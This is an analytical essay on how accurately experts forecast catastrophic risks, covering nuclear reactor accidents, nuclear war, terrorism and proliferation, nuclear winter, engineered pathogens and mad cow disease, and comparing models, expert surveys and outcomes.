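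Near misses are more common than core damage, so they provide more data. For each near miss, analysts estimate the chance that the remaining protections would have failed and the core would have been damaged. They add up these chances and divide by the number of reactor-years. Wheatley and colleagues cite an NRC estimate, made this way, of about one core-damage accident per 435 reactor-years in the United States for 1969–1979. Three Mile Island then prompted a long series of repairs and new procedures, and their own estimate for the years since 1980 is about one in 17,000. If these figures are right, the 1975 estimate was more than 40 times too low for the reactors it described, but about right for the improved fleet that came later. This evidence is not fully independent of PRA, however, because the chance assigned to each near miss comes from a PRA model. Those models are still incomplete.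 The NRC's lacked the sequences behind 30% of the significant near misses in the United States between 2000 and 2010.

Reactor vendors now claim much lower rates. Raju quotes core damage frequencies of one in 1.4 million reactor-years for the French EPR, one in 2 million for the Westinghouse AP1000 and one in 10 million for the Russian reactors at Kudankulam in India. Raju calculates from the accident record that, even if safety has improved steadily and Fukushima counts as one accident, there is about a one in 100 billion chance that the true rate is as low as the EPR figure, the highest of the three.

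That result depends heavily on Raju's assumption that reactors have become at most 50 times safer since the early days. If today's rate is one in 1.4 million, the early rate can then have been no worse than one in 28,000, and we should have seen about 0.14 accidents in all instead of six or eight. If new designs were 1,000 times safer than the first ones, the contradiction would be far weaker. No EPR or AP1000 was running in the period, so the record cannot test those designs directly. It is better evidence against the method that produced the numbers. When the claimed rate is one in a million, even a small chance that the analysts left something out matters more than the rate itself. Boeing similarly expected the batteries of its 787 airliner to vent smoke once in 10 million flight hours, but they did so twice in the first 52,000 hours.

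Raju also asks why vendors refuse to accept liability for accidents in India if they believe their own figures. At the Kudankulam rate, insuring a reactor for the legal maximum of 25 billion rupees should cost about 2,500 rupees a year. The refusal suggests that the companies don't fully trust the numbers, but a cautious company might also refuse because a court or a later government could raise the limit.

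No commercial reactor core is known to have melted since Fukushima. With somewhat more than 400 reactors running, nearly 6,000 reactor-years have accumulated since Raju's count, for a total of around 21,000 by late 2026. The average has therefore improved to about one melt in 2,600 reactor-years. At Raju's rate, the chance of no melts over those 6,000 reactor-years was only about 5% (10% with Fukushima counted once), so reactors have probably become safer than their historical average. The chance was 75% at the 1975 rate and more than 99% at the vendors' rates, so the lack of melts does little to show which of those is closer to the true rate.

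### The cost of the worst accidents

A core damage frequency leaves out how severe the accident will be. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2018) compares the losses that PRA implies with a database of 99 nuclear accidents and incidents from 1952 to 2009. In the database, the chance of a loss of at least S is proportional to 1 ÷ S^0.7, so losses at least ten times as large are only about five times rarer. PRA implies that losses above a billion dollars almost never happen, but they were about 100 times as frequent as calculated.

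To explain the difference, they fitted a simple model of how accidents escalate, in which each stage has some chance of leading to the next and multiplies the damage by some factor. The calculated curve corresponds to a 90% chance and a factor of 1.05, and the real losses to 95% and 1.10. Small errors about each stage compound into large errors about the worst accidents. The chance of an accident continuing through 50 stages is 8% instead of 0.5%, and the damage grows 117-fold instead of 11-fold.

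The hundredfold gap probably exaggerates the error in the original calculations. Rasmussen's team counted property damage outside the plant, including the cost of moving people and cleaning land. The database also includes wrecked equipment and lost electricity production, and it covers other nuclear facilities besides power reactors. Sornette and colleagues warn that the database is not reliable enough to support policy recommendations.

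A larger database shows a similar pattern in the worst accidents. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) covered 174 accidents and found that costly ones had become rarer since the 1970s. After Three Mile Island, the median loss fell to less than a third of its earlier size, but the largest losses became more extreme, and Fukushima alone accounts for nearly 60% of the total. The paper's model gave a 50% chance of another loss at least as large as Three Mile Island within ten years. That period ended in 2025, but a 50% forecast gets the same Brier score whether or not such a loss occurs, so the outcome is almost useless for judging the model.

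### Perrow's case without numbers

Charles Perrow's book *Normal Accidents* (1984) is the best-known verbal argument that reactor disasters are unavoidable. Perrow developed the theory after Three Mile Island, so he did not predict that accident. He recalls in a Montreal Review piece, also titled *Normal Accidents*, that the theory grew out of a paper he was asked to write about the accident in 1979.

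Perrow's *Accidents, Normal*, a later summary of the theory, sorts systems by the two properties he had blamed for that accident: complexity and "tight coupling", which lets a failure spread before anyone can step in. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, since somebody can usually stand in for an absent teacher. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled, which makes them prone to the combinations of small failures that Perrow calls "system accidents". Four failures combined at Three Mile Island. Three had happened before, and the staff could easily have dealt with any of them on its own.

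This is a strong argument against treating a fault tree as complete, but it does not show how much the analysts have left out. The missing combinations might add 1% to the calculated rate or multiply it by 100, and Perrow's theory is compatible with both. He calls system accidents inevitable but rare, and thinks catastrophes are rarer still because so many conditions have to coincide. After the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, which killed at least 4,000 people, the American government counted 17 releases in 20 years that could have been as deadly, but none happened with the wrong wind, a crowd nearby and no warning all at once.

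Admirers have given the theory more credit than Perrow claims for it. MIT Technology Review's *Normal Accidents* (2000) said that Bhopal, Chernobyl, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill had borne out his warnings perfectly. Perrow says that none of them was a system accident, because in each case people made large and avoidable mistakes. This makes the theory hard to test, since accidents with obvious mistakes don't support it and ten years without an accident wouldn't count against it. Fukushima fits the theory only partly. Perrow does list shared connections as a feature of complex systems, but a single wave disabled the backups there, rather than an obscure combination of small failures.

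The lack of a rate matters most for Perrow's advice to abandon, shrink or redesign the systems with the greatest potential for catastrophe. Whether to abandon nuclear power depends partly on how dangerous the alternatives are. At 81, Perrow said in IEEE Spectrum's *A Career That's No Accident* that reactors could be made safer than he had thought, and that he had become more afraid of global warming.

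Perrow's chart of systems also puts "DNA" in the complex and tightly coupled corner, along with nuclear plants, chemical plants and nuclear weapons accidents. The theory gives no way to rank the technologies in that corner by how often they will fail. A reader who accepted it in 1984 would have had no reason to expect fewer disasters from genetic engineering than from reactors.

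## How well were nuclear war, proliferation and nuclear winter forecast?

Reactor analysts could count failed pumps and valves, but nobody has a failure rate for the human decisions that start wars and terrorist attacks, so most forecasts about nuclear weapons have been verbal warnings or numerical judgements. The gloomiest were wrong as dated predictions. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and nine countries have them instead of the 20 or 30 forecast. Specialists did much better when they judged one country at a time. Scientists built physical models of nuclear winter, but the results depend on how much soot burning cities would send into the upper atmosphere, which nobody has measured.

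### War and nuclear terrorism

In December 1960 C. P. Snow, a novelist who had trained as a scientist, told an audience of American scientists that without an agreement to limit nuclear weapons, some of the bombs would certainly go off within ten years. In *Unpopular Essays* (1950), the philosopher Bertrand Russell had expected the end of human life, a return to barbarism or a single world government by the end of the century, unless something quite unforeseeable happened.

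Both forecasts allowed for an exception. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain did agree in 1963 to ban all nuclear tests except underground ones. The arms race still continued and China joined it, much as Snow had feared, but no bomb went off in a war. Russell's exception is so loose that almost any outcome fits it.

The reasoning behind such warnings was better than the dates. In a remark that people often credit to Russell, a man may walk a tightrope safely for ten minutes, but we shouldn't expect him to do it for 200 years. If the chance of nuclear war is p in each year, the chance of at least one in T years is:

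1 − (1 − p)^T

An annual probability of nuclear war of 1% implies a 63% chance of war over a century, while 0.01% implies a chance of about 1%. The size of the danger therefore depends almost entirely on the annual probability, which neither Snow nor Russell had a way to determine.

The political scientist Graham Allison made a more detailed case in *Nuclear Terrorism* (2004). He argued that terrorists wanted a bomb, that states guarded their bomb material badly, and that a competent group could build a crude weapon and smuggle it in. He also judged that, on the current path, a nuclear attack on America within a decade was more likely than not. This probability did not follow from his argument, and no such attack occurred.

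Other experts' estimates varied widely. For *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (2005), US Senator Richard Lugar asked security specialists for the chance of a nuclear attack anywhere in the world within ten years. The 79 answers had an average of 29% and a median of 20%, with one person saying zero and four saying 100%. In an estimate discussed on the weapons-policy blog Arms Control Wonk (2007), the physicist Richard Garwin put the risk of nuclear terrorism at 20% a year, which compounds to almost 90% in a decade. Scouras reviewed such estimates in *Framing the Questions* and doubted that more study would establish the true risk.

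Matthew Bunn of Harvard tried to replace the single guess with a chain of smaller ones. The numerical example in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn, 2006) goes like this:

1. Two terrorist groups are capable of trying, and each has a 30% chance per year of making a serious attempt to get a bomb or bomb material. That gives 0.6 attempts a year.
2. Each attempt takes one of four routes: theft by outsiders (chosen 20% of the time, with a 20% chance of success), theft with an insider's help (30% and 30%), the black market (30% and 20%) or a willing state (20% and 5%). Multiplying each pair and adding the results gives a 20% chance of success.
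3. The group then has a 40% chance of making a working bomb and a 70% chance of delivering and detonating it. The chance that an attempt ends in an explosion is 0.20 × 0.4 × 0.7, or 5.6%.
4. The yearly risk is 1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6, or 3.4%. Over ten years, that compounds to 29%.

The match between Bunn's estimate and the average in Lugar's survey is a coincidence, as Bunn notes, and it would be weak support anyway because Bunn's inputs are also an expert's judgements. Terrorists had made three to six known attempts in 15 years, or 10–20% per group per year, but Bunn used 30% to allow for undetected attempts. Using only the known attempts would give a ten-year risk of 11–21%. Keeping the 30% but halving the chances of getting the material and of making it into a bomb would give 8%.

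The choice of steps matters even more. The political scientist John Mueller counted 20 obstacles in a terrorist's way and calculated that someone with an even chance of clearing each would succeed one time in a million. The security analyst Michael Levi showed that someone with an 80% chance of clearing each of ten obstacles would succeed about one time in ten. Mueller's figure is probably too low because it treats the steps as independent, the same mistake that made backup generators look too safe in early calculations. A group good enough to clear the first ten obstacles would probably have better than even odds on the next.

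Readers can check an explicit model for errors in calculation, which is a clear advantage over a poll such as Lugar's survey. In one of Bunn's examples, better counterterrorism removes a fifth of the groups and cuts the others' chance of success by 40%. Bunn reports that the ten-year risk falls from 29% to 9.4%, but repeating the calculation gives 15%. Bunn seems to have used the yearly risk, 3.4%, where the formula needs the risk per attempt, 5.6%.

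No nuclear terrorist attack has occurred in the 20 years since Bunn's article. To see how strong this evidence is, suppose that in 2006 someone thought three yearly risks equally likely: Garwin's, Bunn's and a much lower one of 0.1%. To apply Bayes' rule, we multiply each starting probability by the chance of 20 years without an attack at that risk, then rescale the results to add up to 100%.

| Yearly risk | Probability in 2006 | Chance of 20 quiet years | Probability in 2026 |
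|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (Garwin) | 33.3% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| 3.4% (Bunn) | 33.3% | 50.1% | 33.5% |
| 0.1% | 33.3% | 98.0% | 65.7% |

The years without an attack all but rule out Garwin's figure, but they favor the lowest risk over Bunn's by only about two to one. These comparisons assume a constant risk, but governments have secured a lot of bomb material since 2006, so Bunn's number could have been right then and too high later. The decades before 1990 add almost no evidence, because Bunn thought there were probably no groups capable of an attack before the late 1980s.

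The period without a nuclear attack is longer for war between states. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and if the yearly risk since then had been 10%, the chance of 77 years without an attack would be about one in 3,300. The absence of an attack is therefore strong evidence against the level of danger Snow described. But the chance would be 46% at a yearly risk of 1% and 93% at 0.1%, so the record is only weak evidence for the lower of these two rates over the higher.

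Near misses might help in estimating the risk of nuclear war. In 1962, by some accounts, a single officer on a Soviet submarine near Cuba stopped the others from firing a nuclear torpedo, and in 1983 a Soviet duty officer correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false. These cases reveal mechanisms that the general warnings left out, but turning them into a rate is much harder than it was for reactors, because there is no equivalent of the model of a reactor plant. For the Cuban crisis we have only judgements, such as President Kennedy's reported view that the chance of war had been between one in three and even. If it was one in three, that crisis alone adds about 0.4 percentage points to the average annual risk since 1949.

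People also disagree about what counts as a near miss. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2022), Philip Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers to long-range questions that had mostly not come due when Tetlock's book appeared in 2005. Among 34 forecasters questioned in 1997, those who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile also saw far more close calls in the Cold War (the correlation was 0.79). Their view may have come from the close calls, or it may have led them to count more events as close calls.

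Among the same forecasters, specialists in the spread of nuclear weapons put the probability of nuclear war within ten years at 5%, and the others put it at 13%. No nuclear war occurred, so the specialists scored better. If one had broken out in the first decade, they would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 on the Brier scale. Because one event could have reversed this ranking, it is poor evidence of skill. Tetlock and colleagues point out that with only one run of history, we can't tell whether the yearly risk was 5% or a billion times smaller.

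### How many countries would get the bomb?

Forecasts of proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries, are easier to score because they can name countries and dates. John F. Kennedy gave the most famous warning at *The President's News Conference* (1963) of 21 March, where he said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. He thought 25 was possible at some point in the 1970s. There were four at the time. Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, reports the 15 to 25 as new nuclear states, but Kennedy was giving totals. Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and he qualified his warning with "unless we are successful".

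Yusuf reviewed six decades of proliferation forecasts and found that most were far too pessimistic, and that independent experts generally did worse than American intelligence agencies. The table compares several forecasts with the outcome. It counts Israel as a nuclear power, although Israel has never declared its weapons, and counts India from its first test in 1974.

| Forecast | Expected | Actual |
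|---|---|---|
| Kennedy, 1963 | Perhaps 10 nuclear powers by 1970 | 6 |
| Kennedy, 1963 | Perhaps 15 or 20 by 1975 | 7 |
| Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, 1963 | At least 8 new ones within a decade | 2 |
| The British analyst Leonard Beaton, 1966 | Up to 32 in all by 1995 | 8 |
| Lugar's experts (median), 2005 | 6 new ones within 20 years | 1 |

Lugar's experts overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons, even though they had more than 40 years of earlier false alarms to learn from. Of the 63 who answered the 20-year question, only three expected fewer than two new nuclear states. North Korea, which tested a bomb in 2006, is the only new nuclear state so far.

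Forecasters were better at predicting which countries would build nuclear weapons than when they would do so. According to Yusuf, every country that built them had been named by at least one forecaster. Four of the eight countries McNamara listed (China, India, Israel and South Africa) eventually built them, though South Africa later dismantled its weapons. But five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, American intelligence still considered mid-1953 the most likely date. Naming the right countries is also less impressive than it seems, because long lists make correct predictions easy.

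The closest thing to a model in this period was a 1960 study by the National Planning Association, an American research group. It used measures of technical and industrial capacity to list 12 countries that could make a few plutonium bombs within five years. Of these, only France, China and India ever made any. The list may have been right about capacity, since Canada and Japan, for example, could clearly have built a bomb. But the study's method was flawed for forecasting what countries would do, because it left out whether they wanted a bomb. The British politician Denis Healey made the same mistake in a verbal argument when he wrote that no country able to build the bomb had yet resisted the temptation.

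Beaton had avoided this mistake in 1962. He and John Maddox argued that the right incentives could keep capable countries from building weapons, and gave Sweden, Canada, India and Israel as examples of restraint. They were right about Sweden and Canada. China tested a bomb in 1964, and two years later Beaton produced the most pessimistic scenario that Yusuf found for the whole Cold War. The verbal argument included no rule for how much a single test should change the forecast.

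The best results come from Tetlock and colleagues. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked a total of 47 people for the probability that each of about 20 countries or groups would openly go nuclear within 5, 10 and 25 years. This happened within 25 years in five of the 42 cases, or 12%. Specialists had given those five cases an average probability of 72% and the others 9%. Their Brier score was 0.05, against 0.08 for the other forecasters and 0.10 for a constant forecast of 12%. The last comparison favours the constant forecast, because nobody could have known the 12% in advance. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a companion paper, reports an "area under the curve" for the 25-year forecasts of 0.97 for specialists and 0.89 for the others. The specialists' score means that if we pick at random one case that went nuclear and one that didn't, they will have given the higher probability to the one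 that did about 97% of the time.

These numbers are less reliable than they look, because only 15 of the forecasters were specialists and the five positive cases came from three countries (India once, and Pakistan and North Korea twice each). Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving questions to give forecasters a fair chance. Specialists did no better than anyone else at forecasting changes to national borders.

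One forecaster's written reasons from 1997 suggest how Tetlock's specialists forecast proliferation as well as they did. The forecaster wrote that many states could build a bomb but powerful forces deterred them. Sanctions would not overcome nationalism in South Asia or North Korea, while Israel and the United States were watching the Middle East. This is a verbal argument about motives, applied country by country. Perhaps that is why Tetlock's specialists did so much better than Lugar's, who had to give a single total and could do so without deciding which countries it included.

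In some cases, the early warnings helped to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons that they predicted. Kennedy got a partial test ban within months of his warning, and most countries later joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. American pressure helped to stop weapons programmes in South Korea and Taiwan, and Yusuf concludes that the superpowers' security guarantees held others back. But a 1960 intelligence estimate had already judged that Italy, Norway, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia and Belgium were becoming able to build a bomb and did not want one. Their restraint can be explained without a treaty, though perhaps not without American protection. Kennedy's totals were probably too high even for a world without a treaty. The research group CNAS (2026) still credits the United States and other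 countries with relative success in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

### Nuclear winter

In December 1983 Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published a paper in *Science* known by their initials, TTAPS. They calculated that smoke from a nuclear war could darken and freeze much of the world. In their main scenario, the two sides exploded 5,000 megatons on cities and military targets. One model estimated the amount of smoke and dust, a second tracked how the particles clumped together and fell or washed out, and a third calculated how much sunlight reached the ground and how far the temperature dropped.

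The share of direct sunlight that gets through smoke falls exponentially as the amount of smoke increases. It equals e^(−τ), where τ, the optical depth, is the mass of smoke above each square metre times the area that each gram blocks. In an invented example, half a gram of smoke above each square metre, with each gram blocking four square metres, gives an optical depth of 2 and lets 14% of the light through. Half as much smoke lets 37% through.

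The five TTAPS scientists found that land temperatures could fall to between −15°C and −25°C, and that as little as 100 megatons on city centres might cause months of frost, even in summer. But their climate model was a single column of air, with no winds, seasons or oceans. They acknowledged that heat from the oceans would reduce the cooling, especially near coasts.

Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider put winds, seasons and oceans into a three-dimensional model. In *Foreign Affairs* in 1986, they reported summer cooling on the order of 10°C, closer to a nuclear autumn than a winter, and dismissed the most apocalyptic conclusions as vanishingly unlikely. This corrected a structural error, and other modellers made the correction within three years. A fall of 10°C in the growing season would still destroy harvests across much of the Northern Hemisphere.

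The Kuwaiti oil fires of 1991 were a partial test of the nuclear winter forecasts. Before Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 wells, Sagan and others warned that the smoke might rise high enough to damage harvests across much of Asia. The smoke turned the sky black at noon in places and cooled the Persian Gulf region by several degrees, but it did not harm Asia's harvests. Peter Hobbs and Lawrence Radke, who flew through the smoke, explained why in *Science* in 1992. There was less smoke than expected, it was less black, it did not rise very high, and it soon left the air.

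While the fires were still burning, a team at the British Meteorological Office used a model to forecast severe regional effects and little global change, so the episode does not show that common sense beat models. The disagreement was mainly about how high the smoke would rise. The Kuwait fires also left the question of nuclear winter unsettled. Hobbs and Radke measured about 3,400 tonnes of soot a day, and at that rate the wells would have taken four years to produce the 5 million tonnes that later researchers assumed for a war between India and Pakistan. Burning wells scattered across a desert may also lift smoke much less than a burning city.

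Later climate models again predict a nuclear winter, given enough soot. In 2019 Joshua Coupe and colleagues put 150 million tonnes of soot into two modern models to represent a war between the United States and Russia. Schiff's *Nuclear Winter Update* calls the study a replay of TTAPS. Both models produced freezing summer temperatures over much of the Northern Hemisphere. Their agreement is good evidence about how the climate would respond to that much soot, but not about whether a war would produce it, since the modellers gave both the same amount. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated the fires themselves, for a war between India and Pakistan. In their simulation, only a small part of the soot reached the stratosphere, and the climate barely changed. Critics replied that the team had assumed a district with too little to burn.

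The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent assessment requested by Congress, divides the problem into six stages and reports major uncertainties and data gaps at every one. The table lists the nearest real evidence for each stage.

| Stage | Nearest evidence | Still untested |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and targets | War plans and past exercises | What leaders would actually do |
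| Fires and soot | Hiroshima and the firebombed cities of the Second World War; Kuwait | How much soot a modern city gives off |
| Rise and spread of smoke | Kuwait; large forest fires | Whether millions of tonnes would reach the stratosphere and stay there |
| Climate | Cooling after volcanic eruptions | The response to a huge mass of soot, which absorbs sunlight where volcanic particles mostly reflect it |
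| Crops and ecosystems | Harvest failures after the Tambora eruption of 1815 | Much deeper cooling over several years |
| Economy and society | Past famines | Collapse of trade after a nuclear war |

Schiff cites satellite observations of smoke from Canadian forest fires in 2017, which kept rising after it reached the stratosphere because sunlight warmed the soot. This is evidence from outside the models for "self-lofting", the process that keeps smoke aloft for years in the models that followed TTAPS. However, the Canadian fires involved far less smoke than a nuclear war would, and forests burn differently from cities.

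The National Academies recommend that several groups run their models on the same cases and compare the results. That could show why Coupe's and Reisner's teams reached such different conclusions, but researchers would still lack measurements of burning cities. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reported that committee members at the launch urged researchers to look less at extreme cases and more at the "realm of possible outcomes". The committee left out radioactive fallout, so even a full understanding of its six stages would not reveal the total harm from a nuclear war.

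## Were the feared biological accidents and attacks forecast correctly?

Genetic engineering has caused no known epidemic, although Perrow put it in the same corner of his chart as nuclear plants and its inventors postponed some of their own experiments in 1974 because they were worried about the risks. Some reassurances about biological risks were wrong, most notably the British government's claim that people could not catch mad cow disease. Models performed well when modellers could keep correcting them with new data. But there were hardly any data in the dispute over engineered influenza, and two calculations of the same kind of risk differed by a factor of about 40 million.

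### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the resulting "recombinant" DNA in bacteria, usually *Escherichia coli*, which also lives in the human gut. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking scientists to put off two types of experiment until somebody had evaluated the hazards. According to Time's *Doomsday*, one type would have made bacteria more toxic or more drug-resistant, and the other involved animal tumour viruses. The fear was that altered bacteria would infect a laboratory worker and spread, carrying the dangerous genes with them, but the letter gave no probability for any of these steps.

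Researchers everywhere observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 some 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on rules for resuming most of the work. The rules required experiments that looked more dangerous to use more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory.

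Around 1979, British regulators adopted a scheme proposed by the biologist Sydney Brenner for scoring the danger of experiments. Each experiment got separate scores for access (the chance that the organism would reach vulnerable cells in a person), expression (the chance that the foreign gene would work there) and damage. The product of the three scores determined how secure the laboratory had to be. The calculation resembles one path through an event tree, but most of the scores were judgements to the nearest few powers of ten. They were more useful for ranking experiments than for predicting accidents, and in 1979 the NRC similarly decided to use reactor probabilities for ranking rather than prediction.

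A team at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) instead tried to make the feared accident happen. They put the complete DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into *E. coli*, then fed or injected the bacteria into mice in a maximum-security laboratory. In 1979 they reported in *Science* that the bacteria had infected none of the mice. Purified material with two joined copies of the viral DNA did cause some infections when injected, but far less efficiently than the virus itself. Critics objected that one virus and one weakened strain of bacteria could not represent every risk. Still, the experiment directly tested the mechanism that had caused the most alarm, without relying on anyone's estimate of how often accidents happen.

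American regulators relaxed the rules in stages from the late 1970s, and most of this work now takes place in ordinary laboratories. Nobody has traced an outbreak to it. If the precautions had been what prevented disaster, we should have seen some harm after regulators dropped them, so the fear of routine gene-splicing was mostly a false alarm. (Berg and colleagues had asked for a delay while people checked, however, which is a much weaker claim than a prediction of disaster.)

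The scientists of 1974 were wrong about how many experiments were dangerous, but their broader worry, that adding a gene could make a germ unexpectedly deadly, was correct. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that they had added a mouse immune-system gene to mousepox while trying to make a contraceptive for mice. The altered virus killed mice that were naturally resistant to mousepox, and even some that had been vaccinated.

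### Two estimates for engineered flu

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. After an outcry, 39 flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to pause such work for 60 days. They extended the pause to about a year, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. In October 2014 the US government suspended new funding for "gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments expected to make influenza or two types of coronavirus more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals.

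Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, complained that extensive verbal arguments on both sides had not settled the question. They offered an illustrative calculation:

1. **Accident rate.** American laboratories working with dangerous germs reported four infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, over 2,044 laboratory-years. That is about 0.2% per laboratory-year.
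2. **Chance of spread.** One simulation gave a 10–20% chance that an infected worker would start an uncontrolled outbreak, and simpler models gave 5–60%. Multiplying 0.2% by 5–60% gives a 0.01–0.12% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year.
3. **Deaths.** Past flu pandemics infected 24–38% of the world's population, then about 7 billion. The new virus might kill between 1% and 60% of the people it infected. That makes 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths.

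The expected toll is then roughly 1,700 to 1.9 million deaths per laboratory-year. The paper originally gave slightly different totals, which Lipsitch and Inglesby later corrected. The high estimate is more than a thousand times the low one, mostly because nobody knew how deadly such a virus would be in people. The accident rate they used was also probably too low for level 3 laboratories, because the four infections came from that level but the 2,044 laboratory-years included other levels too.

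When Lipsitch presented these figures at a symposium that December, Fouchier replied, "I prefer no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense" (Rozell, 2015, *Assessing and Managing the Risks of Potential Pandemic Pathogen Research*). A month later, Fouchier published *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, in which he calculated that an infection would spread beyond a worker in his laboratory, where ten people had access, less than once in 33 billion years.

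Fouchier started from the same accident reports and lowered the risk in eight steps. The table shows how much each one contributes.

| Fouchier's adjustment | Divides the risk by | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Count only viruses, which caused none of the four infections | 4 | Accident reports |
| Count ten workers instead of the average laboratory's 34 | 3.4 | Accident reports |
| Sealed cabinets, training, working in pairs | 10 | Assumption |
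| Vaccinated workers | 2.9 | Studies of ordinary flu vaccine |
| Antiviral drug after any exposure | 5 | Studies of patients |
| Infected workers give off less virus | 100 | Assumption, with some supporting studies |
| Quarantine | 100 | Assumption that 100 contacts fall to one at most |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 | Ferret experiments and judgement |
| **All eight** | **39 million** | |

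Fouchier's estimate of one outbreak in 33 billion years includes three round numbers, 10, 100 and 100, that together reduce the risk by a factor of 100,000. Without them, his estimate would be one outbreak in 330,000 years and would differ from the other estimate by a factor of about 400. Fouchier acknowledged that nobody had measured how much the special containment helped, but called a factor of ten conservative.

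In their *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015), Lipsitch and Inglesby called that factor arbitrary. They thought vaccines and drugs might cut the amount of virus a worker passes on by a factor of five to eight, not 100, and only if somebody noticed the infection in time. They also argued that Fouchier had counted some of this protection twice, because many of the workers in the data used for the original accident rate were already vaccinated against the germs they handled.

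The first adjustment is also less certain than it looks. If an event has not happened in n laboratory-years, the 95% upper limit on its yearly rate is roughly 3 ÷ n. The absence of viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is therefore compatible with a rate of up to 0.15%, not much below the 0.2% that Lipsitch and Inglesby used. Many of those laboratories worked on bacteria, so they provide no evidence about viruses.

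More accurate values for each factor would not fix the calculation, because multiplying them treats the safeguards as independent, the same mistake as in the backup-generator example. Quarantine and emergency drugs both depend on somebody noticing the exposure. If one exposure in ten goes unnoticed, the two measures together can cut the risk at most tenfold, but Fouchier's calculation reduces it 500-fold. Three accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2014 showed how one error can defeat several safeguards. In each, staff sent dangerous material out of a secure laboratory because they wrongly believed it was harmless or uncontaminated, so precautions inside that laboratory could not protect the people who received it.

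Fouchier fairly objected that the other estimate applied the safety record of average laboratories to one with much stricter precautions. Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that these precautions deserved some weight. Fouchier was also right that a virus adapted to ferrets might spread poorly in people. But that also makes the research less useful, since a main purpose was to learn which mutations in wild viruses threaten humans.

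Neither calculation settled the argument, because, as Rozell points out, the two sides disagreed about what counted as evidence. Fouchier dismissed the CDC accidents because nobody had become infected, or because they involved other germs or less secure laboratories, while critics thought the accidents showed how safety procedures fail in general. The explicit models did at least show that containment, viral shedding and quarantine were the inputs that mattered most to the dispute.

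The NIH then paid the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific for an independent assessment. The resulting report, *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016), compared the risks of modified viruses with those of wild ones. The NIH had also asked for the absolute risk, but the firm could not calculate it. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, explain that human error dominated the risk and that almost nobody had measured error rates in laboratories. The only direct source they found was a study of bites suffered by veterinary technicians in Minnesota. For everything else, they borrowed error rates from other industries, mainly aerospace and nuclear power.

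No pandemic is known to have started from these ferret experiments, but that is weak evidence for either side. If ten laboratories did such work for ten years, the chance of no pandemic would be 89% even at the high estimate of 0.12% per laboratory-year. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that the US government announced an end to federal support for "dangerous" gain-of-function research in July 2026. The policy rests on a judgement that in some cases the possible benefits do not outweigh the risks. Nobody has produced an absolute risk estimate that both sides accept.

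### Deaths from mad cow disease

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, destroys the brains of cattle. British scientists identified it in 1986, and by early 2001 Great Britain had confirmed more than 177,000 cases (Ghani et al., 2002). In 1989 a government working party under the zoologist Richard Southwood judged it most unlikely that BSE would affect human health, because sheep had suffered from a similar disease, scrapie, for two centuries without any sign that people caught it. The working party also warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if this judgment was wrong. Ministers mostly left out the warning and told the public that beef was safe.

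In March 1996 the government announced that ten young people had developed variant Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease (vCJD), a new form of a fatal brain disease, and that BSE was the most likely cause. The reassurance had been wrong about whether BSE could harm people, and the question now was how many would die.

Epidemiologists tried to work backwards from the deaths so far. The expected deaths in any year depend on how many people caught the disease in each earlier year and how long it takes to kill them:

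deaths in year t = sum over earlier years s of (infections in year s × chance that the disease takes t − s years to kill)

Only the left-hand side was known, and the early deaths fit very different final tolls equally well. Suppose 20 people have died. The final toll will be 200 if the disease is quick and a tenth of its eventual victims are already dead, but 20,000 if it is slow and only one victim in 1,000 has died.

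The forecasts therefore ranged very widely. In 2000 a team then at Oxford predicted between several dozen and 136,000 deaths, Ingham (2003) reported for Agence France-Presse. A rival group at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine expected no more than a few thousand, according to Infection Control Today's *New Study `Optimistically' Estimates vCJD Death Toll*. The estimates differed largely because the groups considered different maximum incubation periods.

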